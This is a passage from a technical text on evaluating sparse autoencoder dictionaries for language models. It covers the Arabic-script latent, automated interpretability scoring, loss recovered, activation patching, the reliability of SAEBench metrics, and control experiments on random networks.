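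For Arabic, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic letters in their own blocks. The detector therefore sets $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in $s$ comes from those blocks and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens, so the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second.

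The detector needs a different rule for tokens that hold only part of a character. The model's tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter into two bytes, and the second byte also occurs in the letters of many other scripts. For such a token, the detector uses the fraction of the token's occurrences in a random sample that are in Arabic text.

These rules make predictable mistakes. Spaces, newlines and most punctuation lie outside the Arabic blocks, so the detector classifies them as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. It can also mistake non-Arabic text for Arabic, since a byte that belongs to Arabic text only 1% of the time would score about 2, because 1% is well above 0.13%. When the latent and the detector disagree, someone has to read the text to find out which is wrong.

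### Where the Arabic latent fires

Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and is about 600 times as common there as in the data overall. Its share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when the latent's value is above 5.

Bricken and colleagues care most about specificity, because polysemantic neurons typically fire on clearly unrelated things. A latent that fires almost entirely within one rare context can't be polysemantic in that way. The Arabic latent easily meets this standard at high activation values.

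The Arabic-script latent does less well on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits a letter in two, the main latent usually fires only on the second part, and a third latent fires on the first.

Over 40 million tokens, the latent's value had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's score, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. If both signals were simply on or off, this correlation and a specificity of 81% would mean that the latent fires on about two-thirds of Arabic tokens. The real signals vary in strength, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that someone using this latent alone to find Arabic text would miss a fair amount.

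Such gaps are common. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues describe fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for gaps without a detector or a description of the latent. They had a language model write new text resembling the passages on which a latent fires, then checked whether the latent fired on it. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to fire, though human raters confirmed that the new text resembled the original passages. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got larger, across seven kinds of autoencoder. Splitting and absorption would both produce that pattern, since more specific latents take over some of a general latent's tokens.

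A low sensitivity score doesn't always mean that a latent is faulty, though. The base64 latent that fires on encoded readable text would score low if whoever wrote the imitations hadn't noticed that its examples decode to readable text.

### Why low values are harder to read

When the Arabic latent is barely active, three-quarters of its firings are on tokens that the detector doesn't count as Arabic. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, gives three possible causes:

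- The detector may be wrong, as it is when the latent fires on a newline within Arabic text.
- The language model may be unsure. If a latent's value reflects the model's confidence that the text is Arabic, weak firings should sometimes be mistaken. A one-layer model that receives letters in fragments has good reason to be unsure.
- The autoencoder may have too few latents. Features without a latent of their own can then cause weak firings in many other latents.

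The latent's direction may also be slightly off. Suppose the encoder direction is tilted 10 degrees from the Arabic feature towards an unrelated, perpendicular one. If only the Arabic feature is present, at strength 6, the latent reads 5.9. If only the unrelated feature is present, at the same strength, it reads 1.0. The high readings would all be correct, but many low ones would be false. Bricken and colleagues trained this dictionary with an L1 penalty, which does little to discourage weak false firings, so some of the false low readings probably come from the training method. A JumpReLU threshold just above that second reading would remove it.

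Weak firings matter less than strong ones. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its value, so the rare strong firings account for much of its total effect. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each firing of the Arabic latent by its value, most of the total came from Arabic text. They don't have a rigorous version of this argument for deeper models, where later layers could respond to a small change in ways that aren't proportional to its size.

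Weak firings still matter when choosing a label. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the passages where they fire most strongly, and their other meanings appear at weaker activations. A random sample, however, consists mostly of weak firings. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and sampled from each. Some latents kept the same meaning over the whole range, while others kept it over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that.

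### Effect on the output

A dictionary could pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. Training uses only the MLP's activations, not the model's later computation, so a latent's effect on the output is an independent check on its label.

The model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In a one-layer model, the weights show roughly how much each latent adds to each score. To calculate these contributions, which they call logit weights, the researchers multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the MLP's output matrix and then by the matrix that produces the scores, approximating the normalisation step in between. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so they shifted each latent's logit weights to have a median of zero.

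The Arabic latent's weights are near zero for most of the vocabulary and much higher for a small, separate group of tokens. These tokens are Arabic characters and fragments of them, including the two bytes that most often begin an Arabic letter.

Logit weights can exaggerate a latent's role. The amounts added to the logits may be too small to matter, the latent may fire only where something else has already made Arabic tokens very unlikely, or the approximation may be poor. Bricken and colleagues changed the latent's value and ran the rest of the model to rule out these possibilities.

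In an ablation, they removed the latent's contribution from the activation at every token of a passage:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Subtracting one latent from the original activation, rather than replacing the activation with a reconstruction, keeps the autoencoder's other errors out of the result. Without the latent, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well in passages where the latent had fired strongly and, to a lesser extent, in passages where it had fired about half as strongly. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

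Researchers also tried pinning, which holds a latent at a chosen value. They gave the model the numbers 1 to 10, separated by commas, and pinned the Arabic latent at the highest value seen in the data. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

Ablation shows what a latent does in the text where it normally fires, which makes it the better test of the latent's ordinary role. Pinning shows that the latent is enough to cause the behaviour by itself, but it puts the model in a state that ordinary text would hardly ever produce. (Its practical use, known as steering, comes up later.)

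### Is there already a neuron for it?

Dictionary learning would add little if it had only rediscovered a neuron that responds to Arabic. To check for such a neuron, Bricken and colleagues first looked at the 20 passages on which each neuron fires most strongly. Only one neuron's top 20 included any Arabic, with one passage in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. Like any search limited to top examples, this one would miss a neuron that responds to Arabic only at moderate activations.

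The latent's decoder direction is better evidence that the latent isn't a copy of a single neuron. Of the direction's 512 entries, 27 have an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest in absolute value are negative. If the latent were a copy, one entry would be 1 and the rest would be 0.

The effects of those neurons might still cancel out, leaving a latent that mostly matches a single neuron. To check, the researchers looked for the neuron whose activation correlates best with the latent's over 40 million tokens. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activations. The tokens it promotes include some in Russian and Korean. The superposition hypothesis would predict this mixture, because languages rarely appear together and so can share a neuron with little interference.

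In his replication of the work by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found that about 4% of decoder directions could each be described well by a single neuron. Another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many.

The result for Arabic may not hold in larger models, which have far more neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons. On its language task, scores for single neurons in layers 20, 30 and 31 perfectly separated Arabic examples from the others. One task can't show that these neurons are inactive on all other text, but the result means the fourth claim needs to be checked again for each model. A latent that fails the check may still represent a real feature, because some features may line up with a neuron.

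### The same latent in a second model

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start, then trained a dictionary on its activations. They searched the new dictionary for the latent whose values correlated best with those of the Arabic latent over about 41 million tokens. The best match had a correlation of 0.91 and also responded to Arabic script.

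The matching latent is cleaner than the original at values between 0 and 1. The same detector judged both latents, so its mistakes don't explain the difference. The first model or its dictionary must therefore cause some of the unclear low values.

The two latents' logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both latents give high weights to Arabic tokens, but these are a small part of the vocabulary. The weights for all other tokens are small and almost unrelated between the models, and they dominate the correlation. The researchers think these weights would ideally be zero but that superposition prevents this.

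An even more extreme pair fires on "pone", the abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, in citations. The two latents fire on nearly the same tokens (correlation 0.98), but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their other weights are noise. A fairer comparison multiplies a latent's value on each token by its logit weight for the token that follows, which ignores tokens that were unlikely to appear. By that measure, latents that fire together across the two models usually also help predict the same tokens.

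This is weak evidence of universality, as the researchers acknowledge, because the models have the same design and training data. But it makes it unlikely that the Arabic latent is an accident of one training run.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

The other three latents fit their labels less neatly:

| Latent | Correlation with its detector | Most correlated neuron | Correlation with its match in the second model |
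|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | mixture of non-English languages | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | DNA is a sliver of its firings | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | the same multilingual neuron as for Arabic | 0.92 |

The correlations with the detectors aren't directly comparable, because the detectors differ in quality. The DNA detector models DNA as random strings of A, C, G and T. A word like CAT also fits this model, so the detector always evaluates at least two tokens together. It also misses real DNA that contains a space, as in "TGG AGT". When the researchers read a sample of the disagreements, the latent was correct in all but two. In one of those two, it fired on the characters just before a sequence, and ablating it there made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed. The latent sometimes misses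 the first few tokens of a sequence.

Base64 has the lowest correlation, at 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mainly to the detector. The detector treats base64 as random letters, digits and two symbols, so it also flags hexadecimal strings, which have a separate latent. But the base64 latent has gaps too, because another latent handles single digits. The base64 latent's logit weights show no sharp divide between base64 tokens and the rest. A token like "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French, which is a reason to raise its probability only modestly.

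The Hebrew latent is specific to Hebrew at high activations, but it also fires weakly on other scripts. A second latent fires on the byte that begins most Hebrew letters, which accounts for some of the Hebrew tokens the first latent misses. No neuron has text from the main Hebrew Unicode block among its top examples, and the Hebrew latent's correlation with the closest neuron is 0.1.

A researcher who didn't read the passages where the latent and the detector disagree would have ranked the base64 latent far below the DNA latent, even though much of the difference comes from the detectors. The correlation with a detector is most useful for finding passages to read.

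### When a latent's input and output differ

In all four cases, the latent promotes the same kind of text that it fires on. The two can differ, especially in a model with many layers. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war. Together, the feature's inputs and outputs suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

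One study compared ways of labelling 9,600 latents from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, along with a set of neurons. One method gave a language model the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. Others gave it the tokens that the latent promotes, identified either from the weights or from how the studied model's output changed when the researchers amplified the latent.

The researchers then tested each label in two ways. For the input, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output, the researchers generated text while amplifying the latent and, separately, each of two random latents, and a judge had to pick the set that matched the label.

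Labels based on top passages usually did better on the input test, and labels based on promoted tokens did better on the output test. Labels that used both kinds of evidence generally did best on both. The promoted tokens also helped in finding text that activated some supposedly dead latents. Many public labels come from top passages alone, so they are a poor basis for predicting how changing a latent's value will affect the model's output.

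### Reading a latent's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) infer a latent's role without running any text through the model. They compare the latent's encoder direction with the input token embeddings to see which tokens activate it. They compare its decoder direction with the matrix that produces the logits, to see which tokens it promotes, and with the weights of the next layer's attention heads.

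The first test was whether each latent's ten most promoted tokens form a coherent group. To pass, a latent had to promote tokens with similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect had to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B.

These percentages depend on the chosen cut-offs and don't measure how many latents are meaningful. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. With stricter or looser cut-offs, the average percentage ranged from about 10% to 50%. The spelling rule also excludes some latents with a clear meaning. The Arabic-script latent would probably fail it, because two different letters have nothing in common as strings.

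The pattern across layers depends less on the choice of cut-offs. In both Gemma models, the share of latents that passed was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, but by the final layer more than half did. Liu and Deng found the reverse for the tokens that turn a latent on, with many coherent groups early and almost none after the first third of the model. Llama's latents thus seem to detect related input tokens in early layers and promote related output tokens in late ones. The Gemma models don't show this split, probably because they use the same vectors for input and output tokens.

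A latent that fails the token test may still affect attention. An attention head sets how much each token draws from earlier ones by comparing its query vector with each earlier token's key vector. A latent can change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to it, without matching any word. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents that failed the token test had stronger links to attention than those that passed.

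Liu and Deng checked these predictions by ablation. They compared each latent they tested with another that fired on the same token and had a decoder vector of about the same length. Removing a latent that had passed the token test changed the logit of the token it promoted most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. In each set of tests, removing a latent flagged for its effect on queries changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing its comparison latent.

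These comparisons probably overstate the difference between the flagged latents and the comparison latents. Liu and Deng tested each flagged latent in the passage where it fires most strongly, but they did not require the comparison latent to fire equally strongly. Ablating the flagged latent may therefore have removed a much larger vector than ablating the comparison latent. The token test also measured a token chosen because the flagged latent promotes it, and there was no reason to expect the comparison latent to affect that token. The ablations support the predictions about what each flagged latent affects, but they are weaker evidence that the other latents do little.

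## Measuring a whole dictionary

A detector like the one for Arabic would be hard to write for most latents, and a dictionary can have more than 100,000 of them. Researchers therefore score whole dictionaries on how readable the latents are, how well the model still works on reconstructed activations, and how narrowly the latents locate the cause of a behaviour.

### How readable is the typical latent?

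Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken's co-authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each one's range of values into 11 equal intervals, and he scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. An interval scored higher if he was confident of an explanation, if the explanation was specific, and if both the text and the promoted tokens fitted it. The team considered an interval quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't even guess what the neuron represented.

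One rater's taste can hardly account for such a large gap. But the median leaves out some of the worst latents. Before the rating, the researchers set aside 168 latents that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. Together these make up 11% of the dictionary.

To cover more latents, researchers had Anthropic's model Claude write a description of each one from text where that latent fires. Claude then used the description to predict the latent's values on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Its predictions were clearly better for latents than for neurons.

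Another test compared the descriptions with the model's output. Claude saw a mix of tokens, half strongly promoted by the latent and half random, and used the description to predict which ones the latent promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Claude had written the descriptions from the text where each latent fires, so this result suggests that they also capture something about the latent's effect on the output. The result would probably be harder to match in a deeper model, where a latent's inputs and outputs can differ more.

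### The autointerpretability score

Cunningham and colleagues relied on automated scoring for their comparison, using a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. The procedure for each latent is:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the latent's value on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
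2. Find the 20 fragments where the latent fires most strongly. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the values, and ask for an explanation of when the latent fires.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the value on each token of ten other fragments. Five come from the strongest 20 and five are random fragments in which the latent's value varies.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true values. This is the autointerpretability score.
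5. Skip the latent if its value varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

They used GPT-3.5 for the predictions because scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and OpenAI's public interface didn't provide these for GPT-4.

The last step removes rare latents. The fragments contain 3.2 million tokens in total, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire in about three fragments, too few for it to be scored.

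The third step mixes random fragments with strongly activating ones because ten random fragments contain only 640 tokens, which would rarely include a strong firing. The mixture also makes the task easier, because a description that fits only the strongest firings can still separate them from near-zero values. Scores were much lower with random fragments alone, but the latents still beat the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

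A high score doesn't guarantee that a latent has a single meaning, because a description can list several unrelated things and still make good predictions. The first five latents in one layer-1 dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring one as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns.

### Compared with other directions

The researchers scored 150 directions from each of five sources at each layer of the residual stream:

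- latents from a sparse autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions;
- single coordinates of the residual stream, which serve as its "neurons";
- random directions;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values are least like a bell curve.

ICA is the strongest alternative to sparse autoencoders. It should tend to find rare features because their values are usually near zero and occasionally large, a distribution very unlike a bell curve. But it cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions.

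In the early layers, the autoencoder's latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. Their lead shrank with depth, and by layer 4 they were about level with ICA. In layer 5, the last, they showed only a minimal improvement. ICA was too slow to run on as much data as the autoencoder, so it achieved its scores with only about 4 million activations.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders or the scoring method may work less well in later layers. Latents in those layers can be more complex and may be best described by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 was given only the text where they fire. The language models used for scoring also had trouble with patterns that depend on the previous or next token. The later work on output-based descriptions supports the scoring explanation but doesn't rule out the other.

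The comparison might also favour latents because they fire rarely. A PCA direction is positive on about half of all activations, while a latent's offset keeps it at zero most of the time. The researchers tested this by allowing only the strongest few PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, matching the average L0 of an autoencoder. The difference in firing rate accounted for only a small part of the gap.

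The advantage over neurons and PCA also appears in larger dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope latents scored well above MLP neurons, PCA directions and coordinates of the residual stream. They used a simpler test, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a description of the latent to predict which passages make it fire. Each latent has 14 test passages, ten of them random. If the latent fires on none of the random ones, answering "no" every time would score 71%, so a score of 80% would be only nine points above that baseline.

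All of these averages count each latent once, but some latents do much more of the work. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

In tests of hundreds of autoencoders, the ten most frequent latents had a median combined share of 7.8%, and in some autoencoders more than 30%. These dictionaries had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, so ten barely affect an unweighted average. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. Someone who reads the strongest latents on a token will therefore see worse ones than the average score suggests. Smith and colleagues gave a similar reason for weighting scores by how often each latent fires.

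### How much of the model survives?

A dictionary could consist entirely of readable latents and still miss most of what the model does. To measure this, researchers replace the activations at one site with the autoencoder's reconstructions, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse its predictions become. They usually report the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

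Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{recon}}$ is its loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction no better than zeros scores 0.

The dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79% of the loss, meaning that using its reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the MLP did. One of their dictionaries with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

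Both percentages include every latent, readable or not, as well as the weak firings that are hardest to explain, so they don't measure how much of the MLP anyone understands. In principle, a dictionary with unlimited latents could assign one to each possible activation and recover everything with an L0 of 1, without explaining anything.

A dictionary can also recover a high percentage of the loss while missing many rare features. Suppose the MLP lowers the average loss by 1, and a rare feature lowers the loss by 5 on the one token in a million where it appears. Missing that feature raises the average loss by 0.000005, so a dictionary could miss 10,000 such features and still recover 95% of the loss. Each further percentage point may therefore require far more latents than the last, and the missing features could be the ones a researcher is looking for.

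Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test that would replace the latents' true values with values a language model predicts from their written descriptions, so that only behaviour the descriptions capture would count. They estimated that testing 100,000 latents this way on one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

Cunningham and colleagues report the damage as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25)$, or 0.47.

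The same damage could look small when measured as loss recovered. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed up to that point. If the model then did no better than a uniform guess among its roughly 50,000 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8, compared with the normal 3.2. A dictionary that raised perplexity by 60% would still recover 94% of the loss. Zeroing a single MLP usually does much less harm, so the same percentage there represents a smaller increase in loss. Loss recovered is therefore useful for comparing dictionaries at one site, but not across sites.

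The measure also levels off early in training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The loss recovered was 97.7% with 5 million activations and 99.0% with 500 million. The learned directions kept changing long after the reconstruction had nearly stopped improving, so a good score doesn't show that training has finished.

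### Do the latents pinpoint a behaviour?

If latents match the units that a model computes with, changing a few of them should be enough to change one specific behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, where a model has to name the person who receives something. For example, it should complete "Alice and Bob went shopping, and Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob".

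They tried to make the model respond as if the sentence had contained a different name, such as Vanessa instead of Bob. The method is called activation patching:

1. Run Pythia-410M on the sentence with Vanessa. Save its final predictions and the value of every latent at layer 11, for every token.
2. Run the model on the sentence with Bob, stopping at layer 11, and compute the latents there too.
3. Choose a set $S$ of latents and move each one from its Bob value to its Vanessa value.
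4. Run the remaining layers and compare the predictions with those saved in the first step.

For each token, the edit in the third step is

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} (\bar{f}_i - f_i)\, d_i$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the latent's value in the Vanessa sentence and $f_i$ is its value in the Bob sentence. The edit adds only the differences, so anything that the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays as it was. The researchers measured the remaining gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

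They chose which latents to patch using ACDC, an existing algorithm for finding circuits. It ordered the latents so that each additional patch usually brought the predictions closer to the target on a set of 50 examples. They did the same for PCA directions and for a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty.

The sparse dictionaries came as close to the target as PCA did, with fewer patches and smaller changes to the activations. The dictionary without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so training an autoencoder isn't enough by itself. But the dictionaries with the strongest penalties reconstructed less of the activation, and even patching all their latents left a larger gap to the target.

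This is evidence that the latents divide the activation in a way that suits the task. But it comes from only one task, and PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because it does not favour directions that matter for a particular name. The researchers expected the result to carry over to similar tasks, since the training data was unrelated to this one, but said that more work was needed to confirm this.

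### An apostrophe and a closing parenthesis

They also traced individual latents by hand. One is the apostrophe latent from the previous section, which is also weakly active on other punctuation. Removing it lowered the model's score for "s" more than for any other token, which makes sense because "s" follows the apostrophe in possessives and words like "let's". Other latents respond to the apostrophes in "I'll", "don't" and names like O'Brien, which are followed by different letters. The residual-stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes also fired on unrelated tokens, particularly at lower values.

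Another latent, in the last layer of Pythia-70M, fires inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of a closing parenthesis. To find out what activates it, the researchers took 20 passages where it fired at at least half its maximum value. They removed the previous layer's latents one at a time, reran the model and recorded how much the parenthesis latent's activation fell. Repeating this for the most important latents, layer by layer, produced a tree of causes leading back towards the input. Earlier latents appeared to detect situations that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

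Removing latents one at a time can miss causes. If either of two latents is enough to turn on the parenthesis latent, removing one will have little effect, and neither will look important. The researchers also tried to find connections from the weights alone, by passing a latent's direction through the next MLP and looking for similar directions in the next dictionary, but they found no meaningful ones.

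These cases show that latents can describe part of a computation as well as its input. Like the Arabic latent, they are chosen examples, so we can't tell from them how often such tracing would succeed.

### SAEBench

In 2023, each team chose its own tests, so results were hard to compare. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to run the same eight tests on any dictionary, and released results for more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds.

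| Test | What it does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Measures the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Autointerpretability | Has a language model describe a latent and then pick out the passages where it fires |
| Sparse probing | Tries to detect a labelled concept, such as a profession, from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | Measures how much first-letter information has moved out of the main latents for that letter |
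| RAVEL | Tries to change one fact about a city or person while leaving other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes latents for an unwanted cue and checks whether a biased classifier improves |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes latents for one class and checks whether only that class becomes harder to detect |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents for dangerous biology and checks whether other knowledge survives |

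RAVEL, for example, tests a dictionary by copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With a good dictionary, a researcher could make the model predict that Paris is in Japan but still predict that people there speak French.

SCR starts with a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender to tell the professions apart. The test then zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the gain needed to match a classifier trained for the profession itself. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and that classifier reaches 95%, the score is 10/25, or 0.4. A negative score means that removing the latents made the classifier less accurate.

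The absorption test also counts the partial and shared cases that the original spelling measure missed.

The best dictionary size depends on the score. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and autointerpretability generally improved for every kind of autoencoder, so anyone who looked only at these scores would usually choose the largest dictionary. But absorption got worse for every kind, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. The best L0 also varied by test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for similar layers.

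### How JumpReLU ranks

JumpReLU came third on reconstruction at low L0, behind BatchTopK and TopK. Matryoshka BatchTopK did best on five of the eight tests. Ghosh and colleagues later ran the same suite on dictionaries they trained themselves. The scores below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, an L0 of about 80 and 500 million training tokens. Higher is better in every row.

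| Test | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| Sparse probing (one latent) | 0.718 | 0.782 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.729 | 0.980 |
| RAVEL | 0.582 | 0.607 |
| SCR (20 latents) | 0.255 | 0.433 |
| TPP (20 latents) | 0.022 | 0.091 |
| Unlearning | 0.133 | 0.062 |

JumpReLU is slightly ahead on reconstruction but behind on most other metrics, with the largest difference in absorption. Part of its disadvantage comes from its low L0, since raising L0 to about 160 improved its absorption score to 0.872 and put it just ahead on RAVEL, at 0.630 against 0.624.

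Zhu and colleagues compared JumpReLU with plain TopK at eight combinations of model and layer, using six of the SAEBench tests. JumpReLU scored higher in 39 of the 48 comparisons, but usually by no more than 0.03.

### Can the benchmarks tell good dictionaries from bad?

Whether a difference of 0.03 means anything depends on how noisy and valid each test is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked both for most of the suite, which he had helped to build, but left out absorption and unlearning.

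To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. Sparse probing with one latent averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. If someone tests two dictionaries once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise, so the usual 95% multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78. The smallest difference worth trusting is therefore

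$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.009 \approx 0.035$$

The same calculation gives 0.016 for autointerpretability, 0.004 for RAVEL and about 0.03 for SCR with 20 latents. By this standard, Matryoshka's leads over JumpReLU on sparse probing, RAVEL and SCR exceed the noise, but its lead on autointerpretability does not. The thresholds cover only the noise in running the test, and training the same kind of autoencoder again would add more noise.

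JumpReLU scored higher than TopK on SCR in all eight comparisons. Each lead is too small to trust on its own, but leading in all eight would be unlikely if the differences were pure noise. However, a consistent lead is useful only if a higher SCR score means a better dictionary, and Chanin found strong reasons to doubt that.

He trained 35 autoencoders of five kinds on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. He also built a perfect one by hand, with the correct directions and values. With ten latents removed, SCR ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, dictionaries whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP with ten latents had almost no correlation with how close the directions were (−0.03).

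Both tests also gave some dictionaries lower scores the longer they trained. Ghosh and colleagues' results show the same pattern for one JumpReLU dictionary, whose SCR score fell from 0.369 with 5 million training activations to 0.255 with 500 million. On Pythia-160M, they also found the reverse of the Gemma ranking, with JumpReLU scoring 0.204 on SCR and Matryoshka −0.187 at about 16,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia, and suggested that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well. Chanin's results make it likely that the test itself is part of the problem, and he recommends dropping both SCR and TPP.

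Sparse probing did better on the synthetic data. Its rank correlation with the correctness of the directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks that involved features the dictionary had room for. But probing accuracy can reach its ceiling before the directions are correct. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

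Chanin then shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary. Each latent still fired on the same text but now added another latent's direction, so the dictionary no longer described the activations. Two popular tests did not detect the wrong directions because they use only the encoder. Sparse probing with five latents stayed at 0.86, and autointerpretability stayed at 0.79. The score on RAVEL, which edits the model through the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

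Researchers who want to improve the method have the most difficulty telling similar dictionaries apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with three random starts for each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each set of random starts.

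The other three were RAVEL's main score and two versions of a newer sparse probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. With a single latent, the newer test can detect differences of about 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the original. It would help someone choosing between two dictionaries to run both this test and RAVEL, since only RAVEL uses the decoder. It would also help to train each kind of dictionary from several random starts before trusting a small lead.

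## Controls: random networks, random dictionaries and repeated runs

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary would score if there were nothing to find. Researchers have tried three controls. Training an autoencoder on a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the text alone. Randomising part of the autoencoder shows how much comes from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random initialisation shows which latents depend on the initialisation.

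### Networks that have learned nothing

A model's activations reflect both the text it reads and what it has learned. Patterns in text can survive a pass through any network, so Bricken and colleagues tested whether their latents came from the text alone. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept every individual weight but destroyed what the model had learned. Then they trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

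Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts like LaTeX or computer code. The researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the real model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would produce.

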